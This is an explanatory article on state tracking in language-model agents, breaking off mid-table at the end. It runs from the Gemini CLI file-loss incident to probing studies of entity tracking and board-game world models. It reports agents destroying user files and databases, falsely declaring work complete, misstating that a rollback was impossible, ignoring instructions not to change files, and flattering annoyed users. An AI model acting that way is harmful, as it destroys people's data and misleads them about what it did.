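# How language-model agents lose track of the state of their environment

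## What it means for an agent's beliefs to differ from the environment

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as writing text. The agent runs commands on a computer, calls tools such as a calendar or a database, or makes moves in a game, and then reads the text that comes back. To choose well, it needs correct beliefs about its environment, such as which files exist, what they contain, or which door is locked. Researchers use the term *state tracking* for working out the current state from a starting state and the changes since.

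The *actual state* is the set of facts that hold in the environment at a given moment. The *believed state* is what the agent takes those facts to be, as far as its answers, its internal activity or the assumptions behind its actions reveal it. ("Belief" here implies nothing about consciousness.) A *divergence* is a difference between the actual and believed states on at least one fact that matters to the task.

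### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware who says he is not a developer, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works by typing commands. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into a new folder. Mashable confirmed with Gupta that he wrote the widely shared online account of the incident (*Google Gemini deletes user’s code*, 2025).

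The agent found that it could not rename a folder from inside it, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. *Remediation*, by the engineer Jack Vanlightly, uses the transcript to describe what followed. The agent's command to create the folder (`mkdir`) failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and issued `move` commands to put the files in the new folder. It then listed the old folder, saw no files there, and declared this stage of the work complete. Gupta looked for the new folder and found nothing. When he asked the agent to undo the change, it tried to retrieve the files from a place that did not exist. It eventually wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the data was lost.

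Gupta attributes the loss to how Windows handles the `move` command, according to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). If the destination of a `move` does not exist, Windows treats the destination as a new name for the file. Each file in turn therefore took the name meant for the folder and overwrote the one before. The table below shows this for three invented files, a, b and c, with the new folder's name shortened to "project".

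| After this command | Believed state | Actual state, if Gupta is right |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | a, b and c in the old folder | a, b and c in the old folder |
| create folder "project" | a, b and c in the old folder; "project" is an empty folder | a, b and c in the old folder; no "project" |
| move a | b and c in the old folder; a inside "project" | b and c in the old folder; "project" is a file with a's contents |
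| move b | c in the old folder; a and b inside "project" | c in the old folder; "project" is a file with b's contents; a's contents are gone |
| move c | old folder empty; a, b and c inside "project" | old folder empty; "project" is a file with c's contents; a's and b's are gone |
| list the old folder | no change | no change |

The right-hand column is a shaky reconstruction. Gupta noted that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. In the Hacker News discussion of his post, which frontpage reproduces, several commenters disputed the mechanism. One pointed out that `move` with a wildcard (the agent had typed `move *`, meaning every file) cannot send several files to a single missing name. konomi.app's tutorial *Move to a Different Directory* confirms that a wildcard move to a missing path gives an error, whereas a single file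 sent there is renamed. Microsoft's reference page for `move` also documents that the command prompts for confirmation before overwriting anything, unless it runs inside a batch script. But the transcript apparently came from PowerShell, a different Windows command program. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, PowerShell gives the first file the missing folder's name and then shows an error, so the other files should have stayed where they were.

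Gupta's account could still hold if the agent's software issued a separate `move` for each file from a batch script. In that case, one file called "project" should have survived, but another commenter noticed that no such file appears in the listing of the desktop. Others wondered whether the agent's security restrictions had interfered with commands outside the working folder, or whether `mkdir` had worked and the agent later searched in the wrong place. The failure of `mkdir` also seems to be partly an inference, since the agent wrote "likely". The AI Incident Database uses the word "reportedly" in its title for *Incident 1178*. The accounts do agree that the agent reported a finished job and that the files were not where it believed they were.

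Other users have reported similar failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists many user reports of file damage by Gemini CLI alone. In one, a text replacement failed and the agent rewrote the entire file with incorrect or incomplete content without telling the user. The problem also extends beyond Google and 2025 models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that a later model from Anthropic mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

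### The agent loop and its formal description

All of these agents run in a loop. The model reads the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns an *observation*, such as the output of a command, an error message, or a screenshot. The observation goes into the record, and the model writes the next action. A long task may take hundreds of rounds.

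The standard mathematical description of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is older than language models. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of agent errors, use it as their framework. Its parts are these:

- The state $s$ is the full set of facts that hold in the environment, for instance everything on a disk. The agent never sees it whole.
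- An action $a$ is something the agent does, such as a command or a tool call.
- The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. Lin and colleagues give the example of a command to turn off the lights, which works 90% of the time and in the other 10% changes nothing, because of network delay or a system error.
- An observation $o$ is the partial view of the new state that the agent gets back. The observation function $Z(o \mid s', a)$ gives the probability of each possible observation.
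- The belief $b$ is the agent's estimate of the state. In the classical theory it is a probability for every possible state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The full definition also includes a reward and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and Lin and colleagues add a set of goals, but defining a false belief requires none of these.

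The classical theory also prescribes how a belief should change after an action $a_t$ and an observation $o_{t+1}$:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto Z(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum on the right is a prediction, made by working out where the action would lead from each state the environment might have been in. The factor $Z$ corrects this prediction by raising the probability of states that fit the observation and lowering the rest. The sign $\propto$ means that one then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Language models do not carry out this calculation explicitly, but it is a useful standard of comparison because it separates what an agent could have known from what it could not.

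To illustrate the Gemini case with made-up numbers, suppose the agent is 95% sure that the new folder exists. After moving the files, it lists the old folder and finds it empty, as it should if the new folder exists. If the new folder does not exist, the agent presumably expects the moves to have failed and the files to still be in the old folder, so suppose it gives an empty listing only a 5% chance in that case. Its confidence that the new folder exists should then *rise* to $0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05)$, or about 99.7%. But if the agent knew that moving a file to a missing folder still makes it vanish from the old one, as Gupta thinks happened, an empty listing would be equally likely in both cases and its confidence should stay at 95%. Checking for the new folder directly would have shown whether it existed.

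The usual diagnosis of the incident, from Gupta's analysis as summarized by WinBuzzer, is that the agent lacked a "read-after-write" check, meaning a look at the disk to confirm that a command did what it should. That is right about `mkdir` but incomplete, because the agent did look at the disk after the moves. It looked in the one folder that would be empty whether the moves had succeeded or lost the files. Given the agent's wrong idea of what `move` does, the empty folder was reasonable evidence that the moves had succeeded.

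### Where the believed state comes from

In the survey by Lin and colleagues the agent carries a belief from one round to the next. Each new belief is a function of the old belief, the agent's memory, the last action, the reward and the new observation. Most working agents contain no such object. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, describe the standard arrangement: the model conditions on the history of the interaction,

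$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and this history serves as the belief state. Updating it means adding the latest action and observation to the end.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list, first by adding information from earlier tokens through an operation called attention, and then by a further calculation on each list separately. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. The model uses the activations at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

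The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while the agent works, so information about the disk or the game passes from one round to the next only through the text. Software usually stores the activations for earlier tokens to save time, but each token's activations depend only on the text up to that token. An error message at step 40 can influence later activations but cannot change those the model computed at step 10.

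It is therefore a little misleading to call the history a belief. The history is evidence, and the believed state is a conclusion the model has to draw from it again at every step. This distinction doesn't matter for Abichandani and colleagues, who study whether an agent acts the same way twice from the same starting point, but it matters a lot for state tracking. A history can contain a clear error message while the model acts as if the command had worked. The history also contains the agent's own remarks. If the agent has written "the folder is ready", the model will read that sentence at the next step alongside the computer's real output.

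The software around the model determines what goes into the history. In the thread on frontpage, one user of coding agents described tools that failed to tell the model whether a terminal command had succeeded, cut off the output until it was useless, or left out the contents of a file the user had attached. An agent with such tools may reason without error and still be wrong about what is on the disk. Some agents add a separate written record of the state to the loop, but the model still has to read it and keep it correct.

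### Counting divergence

To measure divergence one needs a list of facts that somebody can check. Call the list $F$, and let each fact $f$ in it be a yes-or-no matter, such as "the folder exists". Write $s_t(f)$ for the true answer after step $t$ and $b_t(f)$ for the agent's. The divergence at step $t$ is then the set of facts on which they differ:

$$D_t = \{\, f \in F : b_t(f) \neq s_t(f) \,\}$$

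Facts about which the agent has no belief don't count as differences between its beliefs and the environment. Not knowing whether a folder exists is much safer than being wrong about it, because an agent that doesn't know has a reason to check.

We can track seven facts about the three files above: whether the folder "project" exists, whether the contents of a, b and c are each inside it, and whether the contents of each still exist anywhere. On Gupta's account, the agent starts with none of these wrong, has one wrong after `mkdir`, and has two, then four, then six wrong after the three moves. At the end, it is right only that the contents of c survive. The errors grew without any further command having to fail, because the agent acted on a false belief and its actions damaged the environment in ways it did not expect.

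The agent's score depends on which facts are checked. If the only fact had been "the old folder is empty", the agent would have scored perfectly throughout. This matters when comparing experiments, because a test that covers every object in a game will detect divergence that a test of the final result misses, though some of that divergence may be harmless.

When the divergence began also matters. An agent may have a *wrong starting belief*, so that $D_0$ is not empty even before it acts. For example, it may assume that it is on a common version of Linux because most of the examples in its training data were. *Belief drift* is divergence that persists or grows over a series of actions. An agent that corrects a wrong starting belief with its first command does not drift. The Gemini agent, as far as anyone can tell, started out right about the files and drifted within a handful of commands.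 Looking around before the first action would correct a wrong starting belief but would not prevent drift that begins later. An experiment that compares beliefs with facts only at the end of a task cannot distinguish the two problems.

### Four sources of divergence

Lin and colleagues sort agent errors by the stage of the loop in which they occur: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization, or communication with other agents. For state tracking, it is more useful to sort errors by how the agent's belief came to differ from the facts, which can happen in four ways.

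An agent may wrongly predict what an action will do. In another incident from July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted investor Jason Lemkin's production database, then told him that a rollback would be impossible. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

An agent may understand each change and still combine them wrongly. If a file is renamed and moved to another folder, and its old name is then given to a different file, each step is simple, but working out what is in report.txt now requires combining all of them in the right order. One commenter interprets the Gemini incident as this kind of error, in which the agent put the new folder beside the working folder, lost track of its location, and searched inside the working folder.

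A *silent change* is a change in the environment that none of the agent's observations show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report from a user who had five agents running and could not work out which one or more of them were deleting project files in the background. Any other agent that had read those files earlier would now falsely believe they still existed, even though it had made no error in reasoning.

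An agent may also observe the relevant fact and fail to use it. When the observation contradicts an existing belief and the agent keeps that belief, this is called *belief inertia*. A commenter in the thread on frontpage described a milder version. Claude was working through a to-do list and started on an item already marked as done. It deleted the existing files in the relevant folder and wrote new ones.

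These causes often combine, because a wrong prediction does little harm if the next observation corrects it. A lasting divergence therefore usually needs one failure to start it and another to keep it going. The causes of the Gemini incident are only partly clear. The agent wrongly predicted that `mkdir` would work. If the computer returned an error message and the model received it, the agent also ignored an observation. If the message never reached the model, the surrounding software was at fault, and a better model might have made the same mistake unless it checked that the command had worked.

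### Three ways to measure a belief

In an experiment, researchers can easily check the actual state of a computer, but it is harder to determine what state the agent believes the computer is in. They have three methods for doing this.

The simplest way to find out what an agent believes is to stop it at some step and ask the model, for example, whether the folder exists. This works with any model, including commercial ones with secret internals. The drawback is that the question becomes part of the text the model reads, and may itself prompt a doubt. The model also computes its answer afresh instead of reporting an earlier computation. A commenter in the Hacker News thread proposed a demonstration in which one writes a false history of things the model never did and asks why it did them, and the model supplies reasons. Gemini's remark that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" is an answer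 of this sort. It shows what the model concluded after the files had gone missing, but is little evidence of what it assumed when it issued the `move` command.

A second method is to read the model's activations. Researchers run the model on many texts in which they know the true state, record the activations at some layer, and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a fact from them, such as which of several boxes holds a key. (A question put to the model for the same purpose is also called a probe.) If the probe does well on new texts, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test that, researchers can alter the activations and see whether the model's answer changes to match. These methods require access to the model's internals, so researchers outside AI companies mostly use them on open models.

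The last method is to infer the belief from the agent's actions. An agent that moves files into a folder is acting as if the folder exists. Of the three methods, this is the closest to what people care about, since the action is what destroys the file. But one action can fit several beliefs. The Gemini agent may have had a false belief about the folder, or it may have typed `mkdir` and then `move` because the two so often follow each other, without estimating whether the folder existed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report that Gemini CLI deleted a user's files despite an instruction not to change anything else. The deletion alone is not enough to determine whether the agent mistook the files for its own temporary files or knew whose they were and disregarded the instruction.

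The three methods can disagree about the same model at the same moment. A user in the thread on frontpage complained about assistants that write code using a command that doesn't exist and then, when challenged, reply that the command doesn't exist. The code suggests that the model believed the command existed, but its reply suggests that it didn't. The model may have had the right information and failed to use it when writing the code. Or it may have just been agreeing with an annoyed user, as models tend to do, and would have disowned a real command just as readily. Telling these apart would require challenging the model about real commands too, and counting how often it agrees that they don't exist.

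## How models track objects through a series of described changes

The simplest way to study state tracking is to test a model on text alone, without a computer to operate. The model reads a description of a situation and a list of changes to it, then answers a question about the final state. The text mentions every change, and every change succeeds, so a wrong answer means the model combined the facts incorrectly, not that it missed a silent change or misunderstood a command. When the facts concern named objects, such as which box a key is in, researchers call the skill *entity tracking*.

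### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced the most influential test of this skill. Each problem describes seven boxes that hold up to three everyday objects each, followed by up to twelve operations. An operation puts a new object into a box, removes an object, or moves one to another box. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains ...", and its answer counts only if it names every object in the box and nothing else. Here is an invented problem in the same style:

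> Box 0 contains the cup, Box 1 contains the rope, Box 2 contains the coin and the letter, Box 3 contains the shoe, Box 4 contains the drum, Box 5 contains the map and the lamp, Box 6 contains the spoon. Put the bell into Box 4. Remove the letter from Box 2. Move the lamp from Box 5 to Box 2. Move the drum from Box 4 to Box 0. Remove the coin from Box 2. Box 2 contains ...

The answer is the lamp. The full solution looks like this, with each move counting as an operation on both boxes involved:

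| Box | At the start | At the end | Operations on this box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cup | cup, drum | 1 |
| 1 | rope | rope | 0 |
| 2 | coin, letter | lamp | 3 |
| 3 | shoe | shoe | 0 |
| 4 | drum | bell | 2 |
| 5 | map, lamp | map | 1 |
| 6 | spoon | spoon | 0 |

Kim and Schuster deliberately used objects in numbered boxes so that a model couldn't rely on common knowledge to guess where things are. In a recipe, a model can guess that the eggs end up in a bowl because eggs usually do, but it has no similar reason to place a drum in Box 0. Kim and Schuster also left out any operation that empties a whole box, because a word like "drain" tells the model that the box is now empty, whatever it held before.

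The last column of the table is important because a program that ignored every operation and repeated the opening description would still get boxes 1, 3 and 6 right, scoring 43%. Researchers therefore report accuracy separately by the number of operations affecting each box. The total number of operations in the text is a poor substitute because all twelve might affect boxes other than the one being tested.

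A single overall score can be misleading because it combines boxes that changed with boxes that didn't. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024), Llama 7B, a small open model from Meta, got 98% of untouched boxes right but only 4.3% of changed ones, for an overall score of 28.7%. A version with extra training on arithmetic did slightly better on the changed boxes, at 5.9%, but its overall score was lower, at 27.6%, because it copied the contents of untouched boxes less reliably. Someone who saw only the overall scores would conclude that the arithmetic training had made tracking worse.

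### Scores since 2023, and the effect of training on code

In 2023, Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and Google's much smaller Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. Only the GPT-3.5 series did better. One model in that series, text-davinci-003, was still right in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the box in question. This beat a fairly strong guessing method that picks up to three objects from those the text mentions together with the box.

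It did worse on a variant with operations such as "move the contents of Box 3 to Box 5", which don't name the objects that move. Its accuracy fell quickly towards the guessing level as operations accumulated. The variant is harder because the model has to know what is in Box 3 at that point. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. An apple starts in box A. Someone moves the contents of A to B, puts a book into A, and then moves the contents of B back to A. The later steps don't mention the apple, but it ends up in A with the book.

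OpenAI disclosed little about how GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3, but two known differences were training on a lot of computer code and further training on human feedback. Kim and Schuster found that a GPT-3.5 model trained on code but not on human feedback also beat the GPT-3 models, which suggested that the code training made the difference. To check this on open models, Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models in which one had received additional training on code. The code versions of Llama 2 were clearly better at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and so was DeepSeek's code model at 7 billion. The gains were small for Llama 2 at 7 billion and Google's Gemma at 8 billion. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right.

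Kim and Schuster speculate that code gives models more practice at tracking changes. A program assigns a value to a variable, changes it and uses it again many lines later, so predicting the next line often requires knowing the current value. Another possible explanation is that the code models had trained for longer. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent gain, which is evidence against this explanation, but some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. The question now matters somewhat less in practice because developers routinely include code in the training data.

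Scores have risen since then. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, saw two worked examples and then scored 91% on boxes with one operation and 57% on boxes with seven. Without the examples, and with only a sentence to continue, it scored 29% on boxes with one operation. Part of that gap probably comes from the wording of the unfinished sentence rather than from poor tracking. The sentence ended in "contains the", which leaves no grammatical way to say that a box is empty, and Tang and colleagues traced many of the errors made by a smaller model, CodeLlama-13B, to empty boxes.

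The newest behavioural study found much better results for small models. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced the boxes with short stories about someone tidying a room, for example putting a pen in a drawer and finding a coin there. They tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer. When people had to name the object's final place, they got 87% right on the simplest stories and 65% on the hardest they saw, which had three objects. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were almost perfect at every level. Pythia, an open model with 410 million parameters, matched people on a version with two options. Replacing the objects with made-up words or improbable objects such as a volcano changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the models weren't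 relying on where keys and pens usually go.

The comparison with people somewhat overstates the models' ability. The readers seem to have answered from memory, while a transformer can look back at every word. The small model was also scored on which of two continuations it found more probable, so guessing would score 50%. In several of the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the wrong continuation has the object taken out of a container that the story never mentioned, which a model could reject without tracking anything. The stories are also easier than the box task. The model only has to locate one object, and in the printed examples the answer is always the last container mentioned for that object. To say what is in a box, a model must find every object that went in and leave out those that came out.

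Drożdż and Heilbron are therefore right that the model size needed depends on how one measures tracking, but their result doesn't show that a 410-million-parameter model could follow seven changes to a box. It also doesn't settle the question about code, since Pythia's training data included some. None of these studies tests the frontier models of late 2026 on the boxes task. Those models would presumably score higher, especially if allowed to write out each step.

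### Evidence that models represent a world

A model that answers correctly might have kept track of the state of all the boxes as it read, or it might have searched the text only when asked. To find out which, researchers have used probes to look for that state in the model's activations.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed the activations of two early models, BART and T5. In one test, the text described seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gave instructions to pour, mix or drain them. They used a *linear* probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations and so is too simple to work out the answer itself. It recovered the correct contents of about 75% of the beakers.

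This is weaker evidence of tracking than it seems. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results using the same split as in the boxes task and found that in 87.6% of the cases the beaker had either not changed or ended up empty. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases and in only 3.1% of the others.

Li, Nye and Andreas also altered the activations. They gave the model one text that drained the first beaker and another that drained the second, then copied the second beaker's activations from the second run into the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty. After the swap, the model's next instruction was consistent with both being empty 58% of the time for BART and 75% for T5, up from 20% and 38%. The activations therefore influenced what the model wrote. But the word "drain" is enough to show that a beaker is empty, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models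 can combine several changes.

Experiments with board games gave much stronger results. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. Its input was only the sequence of squares played, without the board or the rules. The move it predicted as most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A model trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves made almost as few mistakes, which showed that Othello-GPT hadn't memorized the games.

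Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong when reading the board from Othello-GPT's activations. A slightly more powerful probe, a small neural network, reduced the error rate to 1.7%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because researchers trained them to classify discs as black or white, while the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right on 99.6% of squares.

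A probe can read facts that a model never uses, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the activations to make a disc appear to belong to the other player, then checked whether the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left alone, which is strong evidence that the model uses this information. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also found the board layout in seven language models after training them on Othello.

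Similar results appear in chess models trained on games between people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model on 16 million of these games. A probe on the model identified 99.6% of squares correctly, or about one wrong square for every four boards, compared with 75% for a probe on an untrained network. When Karvonen deleted a piece from the model's internal board, 92% of its next moves were legal on the altered board, up from 41% before the deletion.

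Nanda and colleagues found that late in an Othello game, the model often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board appears. It may be using a shortcut, since by then almost any empty square is a legal move. Familiar games can also make tracking look better than it is. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained several kinds of small model to output the complete position after every move, then tested them on new human games and on games of random legal moves. Differences between the models largely disappeared on the human games at around 18 million parameters, but on random games of the same length they remained at the largest size tested, about 43 million. A model can apparently learn what chess positions usually look like without reliably learning how the pieces move.

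### How a model links an object to its box

Unlike a list of moves, the boxes task requires the model to know which object goes with which box. Researchers call this *binding*, and they understand it fairly well for boxes whose contents never change.

Attention in a transformer is the work of many separate *heads*, each of which looks for certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. Suppose the text lists several boxes, says that the apple is in Box F, and ends with "Box F contains the". According to Tang and colleagues, who build on work by Prakash and others, four groups of heads produce the answer:

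1. At the first mention of Box F, some heads record where the apple comes in the list, for example that it is the third object.
2. At the second mention of Box F, in the question, other heads look back to the first mention and pick up this position.
3. At the last word, "the", a further group takes over the position.
4. In later layers, a final group uses the position to find the apple in the text, and makes "apple" the likeliest next word.

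Most of this chain therefore carries the object's position in the list rather than its name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists 40 attention heads that do the final step in the original Llama 7B.

Tang and colleagues found that models process a sentence such as "Put the watch into Box 1" in much the same way. Different heads record the position, but they encode it in the same form, and many of the heads that retrieve the object at the end are the same.

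### Collecting the facts when the question comes

In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues tested whether a language model keeps an inventory of all the boxes as it reads. They studied three open models, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, and most of the detailed results come from CodeLlama-13B. The models had to continue the text directly, without first reasoning in writing.

If a model kept an inventory, its activations at the end of the text should reveal where every object is, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues tested this by training a *global* probe for each of the 100 objects in the dataset to predict which of the seven boxes the object was in, if any. They also trained *local* probes to predict only whether the object was in the box the question was about. All the probes used the activations at the last word before the answer.

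For objects that the text mentioned, the global probes were right less than 30% of the time, while the local probes were right nearly 90% of the time. Other probes easily detected whether the text had mentioned an object at all, so the model did have some information about every object, but that information was not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

These two percentages aren't directly comparable. A global probe has eight options and a local probe has two, and most objects in a text aren't in the queried box, so a local probe that always answered "no" would also score well. The local probes' recall and precision are more informative. At the last word, the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there. Two words earlier, at the box's number, these figures were 36% and 9%. The box's contents therefore become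 readable only at the last word, and even there the probes make many errors.

Probes found little sign that the model keeps an inventory at the operations themselves, with each operation leaving an updated record of the box it changes for the model to consult later. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes recovered 29% of the objects in the affected box, and only 13% of their positive answers were correct. There was also little sign that the model applies the operations one after another while it processes the last word, moving from the original contents in the early layers to the final contents in the later ones. If it did, a probe for the contents before the last operation should work best in an earlier layer than a probe for the final contents, but the two peaked in about the same layers.

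Tang and colleagues conclude that the models don't update a state as they read, but collect the relevant facts from the whole text in parallel when the question comes. The evidence so far is that linear probes failed to find an updated state, but the Othello work showed that a linear probe can fail because researchers looked for the wrong version of a fact. Tang and colleagues then provided better evidence by working out how the models handle removal and using this to predict mistakes that nobody had tested for.

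### A "removed" tag that ignores the box

Removal is difficult for a model that finds a box's contents by retrieving object names from the text. "Remove the jar from Box 2" mentions the jar and Box 2 together, just as "Put the jar in Box 2" does, so the model needs some way to exclude the jar when asked what Box 2 contains.

Tang and colleagues compared the scores the model gave each object as the next word, with and without a sentence saying that an object had been removed. The sentence raised most objects' scores but raised the removed object's much less, so that object fell behind the others. This happened even when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question.

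They then found a signal in the activations that marks an object as removed, which they call a "remove tag". A probe could read it at both the object's name and the box's number in the sentence describing the removal. To see which one the model used, they erased the tag in one place at a time. Erasing it at the object's name made the model list the object again, while erasing it at the box's number changed nothing. The model therefore uses the tag attached to "jar", not one attached to "jar in Box 2", and this tag suppresses the jar in every box.

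Suppressing the word for a removed object does no harm in the original boxes task, because no two boxes ever contain the same kind of object. If the jar has been taken out of Box 2 and not put in another box, no box contains a jar. A model can therefore handle every removal correctly without representing which box the object came from.

Tang and colleagues used this to write three kinds of problem in which the shortcut gives a wrong answer, with 300 examples of each.

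Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Nothing should change, but a model with a global tag will omit the hat when asked about Box 3.

Two boxes can contain the same kind of object. For example, Box 0 might contain a pill, and Box 3 a jar and a pill. If the text then describes removing the pill from Box 0, the model should still list the pill in Box 3.

The text describes removing the peach from Box 1 and then putting it into Box 0. The model should list the peach in Box 0, unless the old tag still suppresses it.

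The table shows how often each model left out the object as predicted. It also shows what happened when Tang and colleagues tried to repair the failed cases by erasing the tag at the object's name in a single layer.

| Problem | 13B: object wrongly left out | 70B: object wrongly left out | 13B: failures repaired | 70B: failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an absent object | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
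| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Putting an object back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The pill problem is the most convincing because a faulty instruction can't explain the failures, as it could in the hat problem, where a helpful reader might assume that the writer meant the hat in Box 3. A 70-billion-parameter model still made the predicted mistake on the pill problem in about a quarter of cases. Erasing one signal in one layer repairs about three quarters of these failures, which is good evidence that the tag causes them.

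The repair helps less with the peach in the 13B model, probably because erasing the tag doesn't show that the put came after the remove, and the model still has to get the order right. The 70B model's 50% means almost nothing, since that model failed in only about three of the 300 cases. It handled the order of events well here, so it does more than add up tags regardless of order. Tang and colleagues did not work out the full mechanism of removal, but they see hints of a box-specific signal that is too weak to override the global one.

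### Why the game models are different

Othello-GPT represents the board in its activations and demonstrably uses that representation, but no one has found a record in CodeLlama-13B of what seven boxes contain. Both models are transformers, so architecture alone can't explain the difference.

Li, Guo and Andreas trained small models to follow a series of reshufflings, and those models combined the changes step by step through their layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that models don't do this in the boxes task because of how the task is worded. The answer is always a word that already appears in the text, and each operation names the object it affects. A model can often answer correctly by finding the right words and ignoring the wrong ones, so training puts little pressure on it to learn to maintain a state. Tang and colleagues also cite work suggesting that ordinary training doesn't encourage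 a model to compute facts it doesn't need for its task.

The same explanation seems to fit Othello, though Tang and colleagues don't apply it in detail. A move in Othello names only the square where the new disc goes. The text doesn't list the discs that the move flips, which may lie in several directions, so the model can't fetch them. The legal moves also depend on discs all over the board, so the model needs to know the state of most of the board at every turn. The model can use fetching to find empty squares. According to Nanda and colleagues, Othello-GPT identifies these mainly by checking, in its first layer, which squares earlier moves have named.

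If this is right, operations that don't name their objects, such as "move the contents of Box 3 to Box 5", should be especially hard for a model that relies on fetching. The steep decline of text-davinci-003 on that variant in 2023 is consistent with this. But nobody has examined that model's internals, and Tang and colleagues didn't include such operations.

### An agent that does not know its next question

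Tang and colleagues didn't study agents, so applying their result to agents requires inference. In the boxes task, a model reads a short text and then gets one question, whereas an agent reads a command's output without knowing whether its next action, or one fifty steps later, will depend on it.

If agents work like these models, they don't update an internal map of the disk when an error message arrives, and the message affects a later command only if the model looks it up at that point. This is not necessarily a defect, because an agent's history may contain thousands of facts it will never need. A model that can look back at the text loses nothing by waiting until it needs a fact, as long as it then looks for the right one.

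Something has to prompt the model to look up an object's state. In the boxes task, the final sentence does this by naming the box. An agent about to type a `move` command needs the name of the destination folder, and it can copy this from its own earlier `mkdir` command without being prompted to check whether the folder exists. The Gemini incident would fit this pattern, but it fits other explanations too. The same mechanism might explain why some assistants disown a made-up command when challenged, because the challenge is a different question and may lead the model to combine different facts.

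The problems with the hat, the pill and the peach have close equivalents on a computer. In routine software work, an agent may try to delete a file that isn't in the folder it names, delete `config.json` in one folder while another folder has a file of the same name, or delete a folder and create it again. A model with a global tag would tend to act as if the surviving file or recreated folder were gone.

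Agents may make fewer such mistakes in practice, because full file paths distinguish two files more clearly than the word "pill" distinguishes two pills, an agent can list a folder to check its contents, and the 70B model had lower failure rates on all three problems. Llama-3.1-70B is also a 2024 model, and it had to answer here without any written reasoning. It is unclear whether the frontier models of late 2026 still use a global tag or now keep something closer to an inventory.

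## Why a fixed number of layers limits state tracking

In the boxes task, each operation names the object it affects, so a model can often answer by finding and copying the relevant words. With other kinds of change, no part of the text states the answer. For some of these, computer scientists have good reason to think that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the state over arbitrarily long sequences without writing down intermediate results.

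### Overwriting, toggling and swapping

Suppose a program replaces the contents of a settings file a hundred times. The file's final contents depend only on the last write. This suits a transformer, which just has to find that write.

If the program instead flips a setting between on and off, missing a single flip gives the wrong answer. But the order of the flips doesn't matter. A reader only needs to know whether the number of flips is odd or even, which mathematicians call its *parity*.

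Swaps are harder because their order matters too. Swapping two files usually takes three renames: `1.txt` to `tmp`, then `3.txt` to `1.txt`, then `tmp` to `3.txt`. The table shows how five swaps change the contents of five files, which initially contain the texts A to E.

| After swapping | 1.txt | 2.txt | 3.txt | 4.txt | 5.txt |
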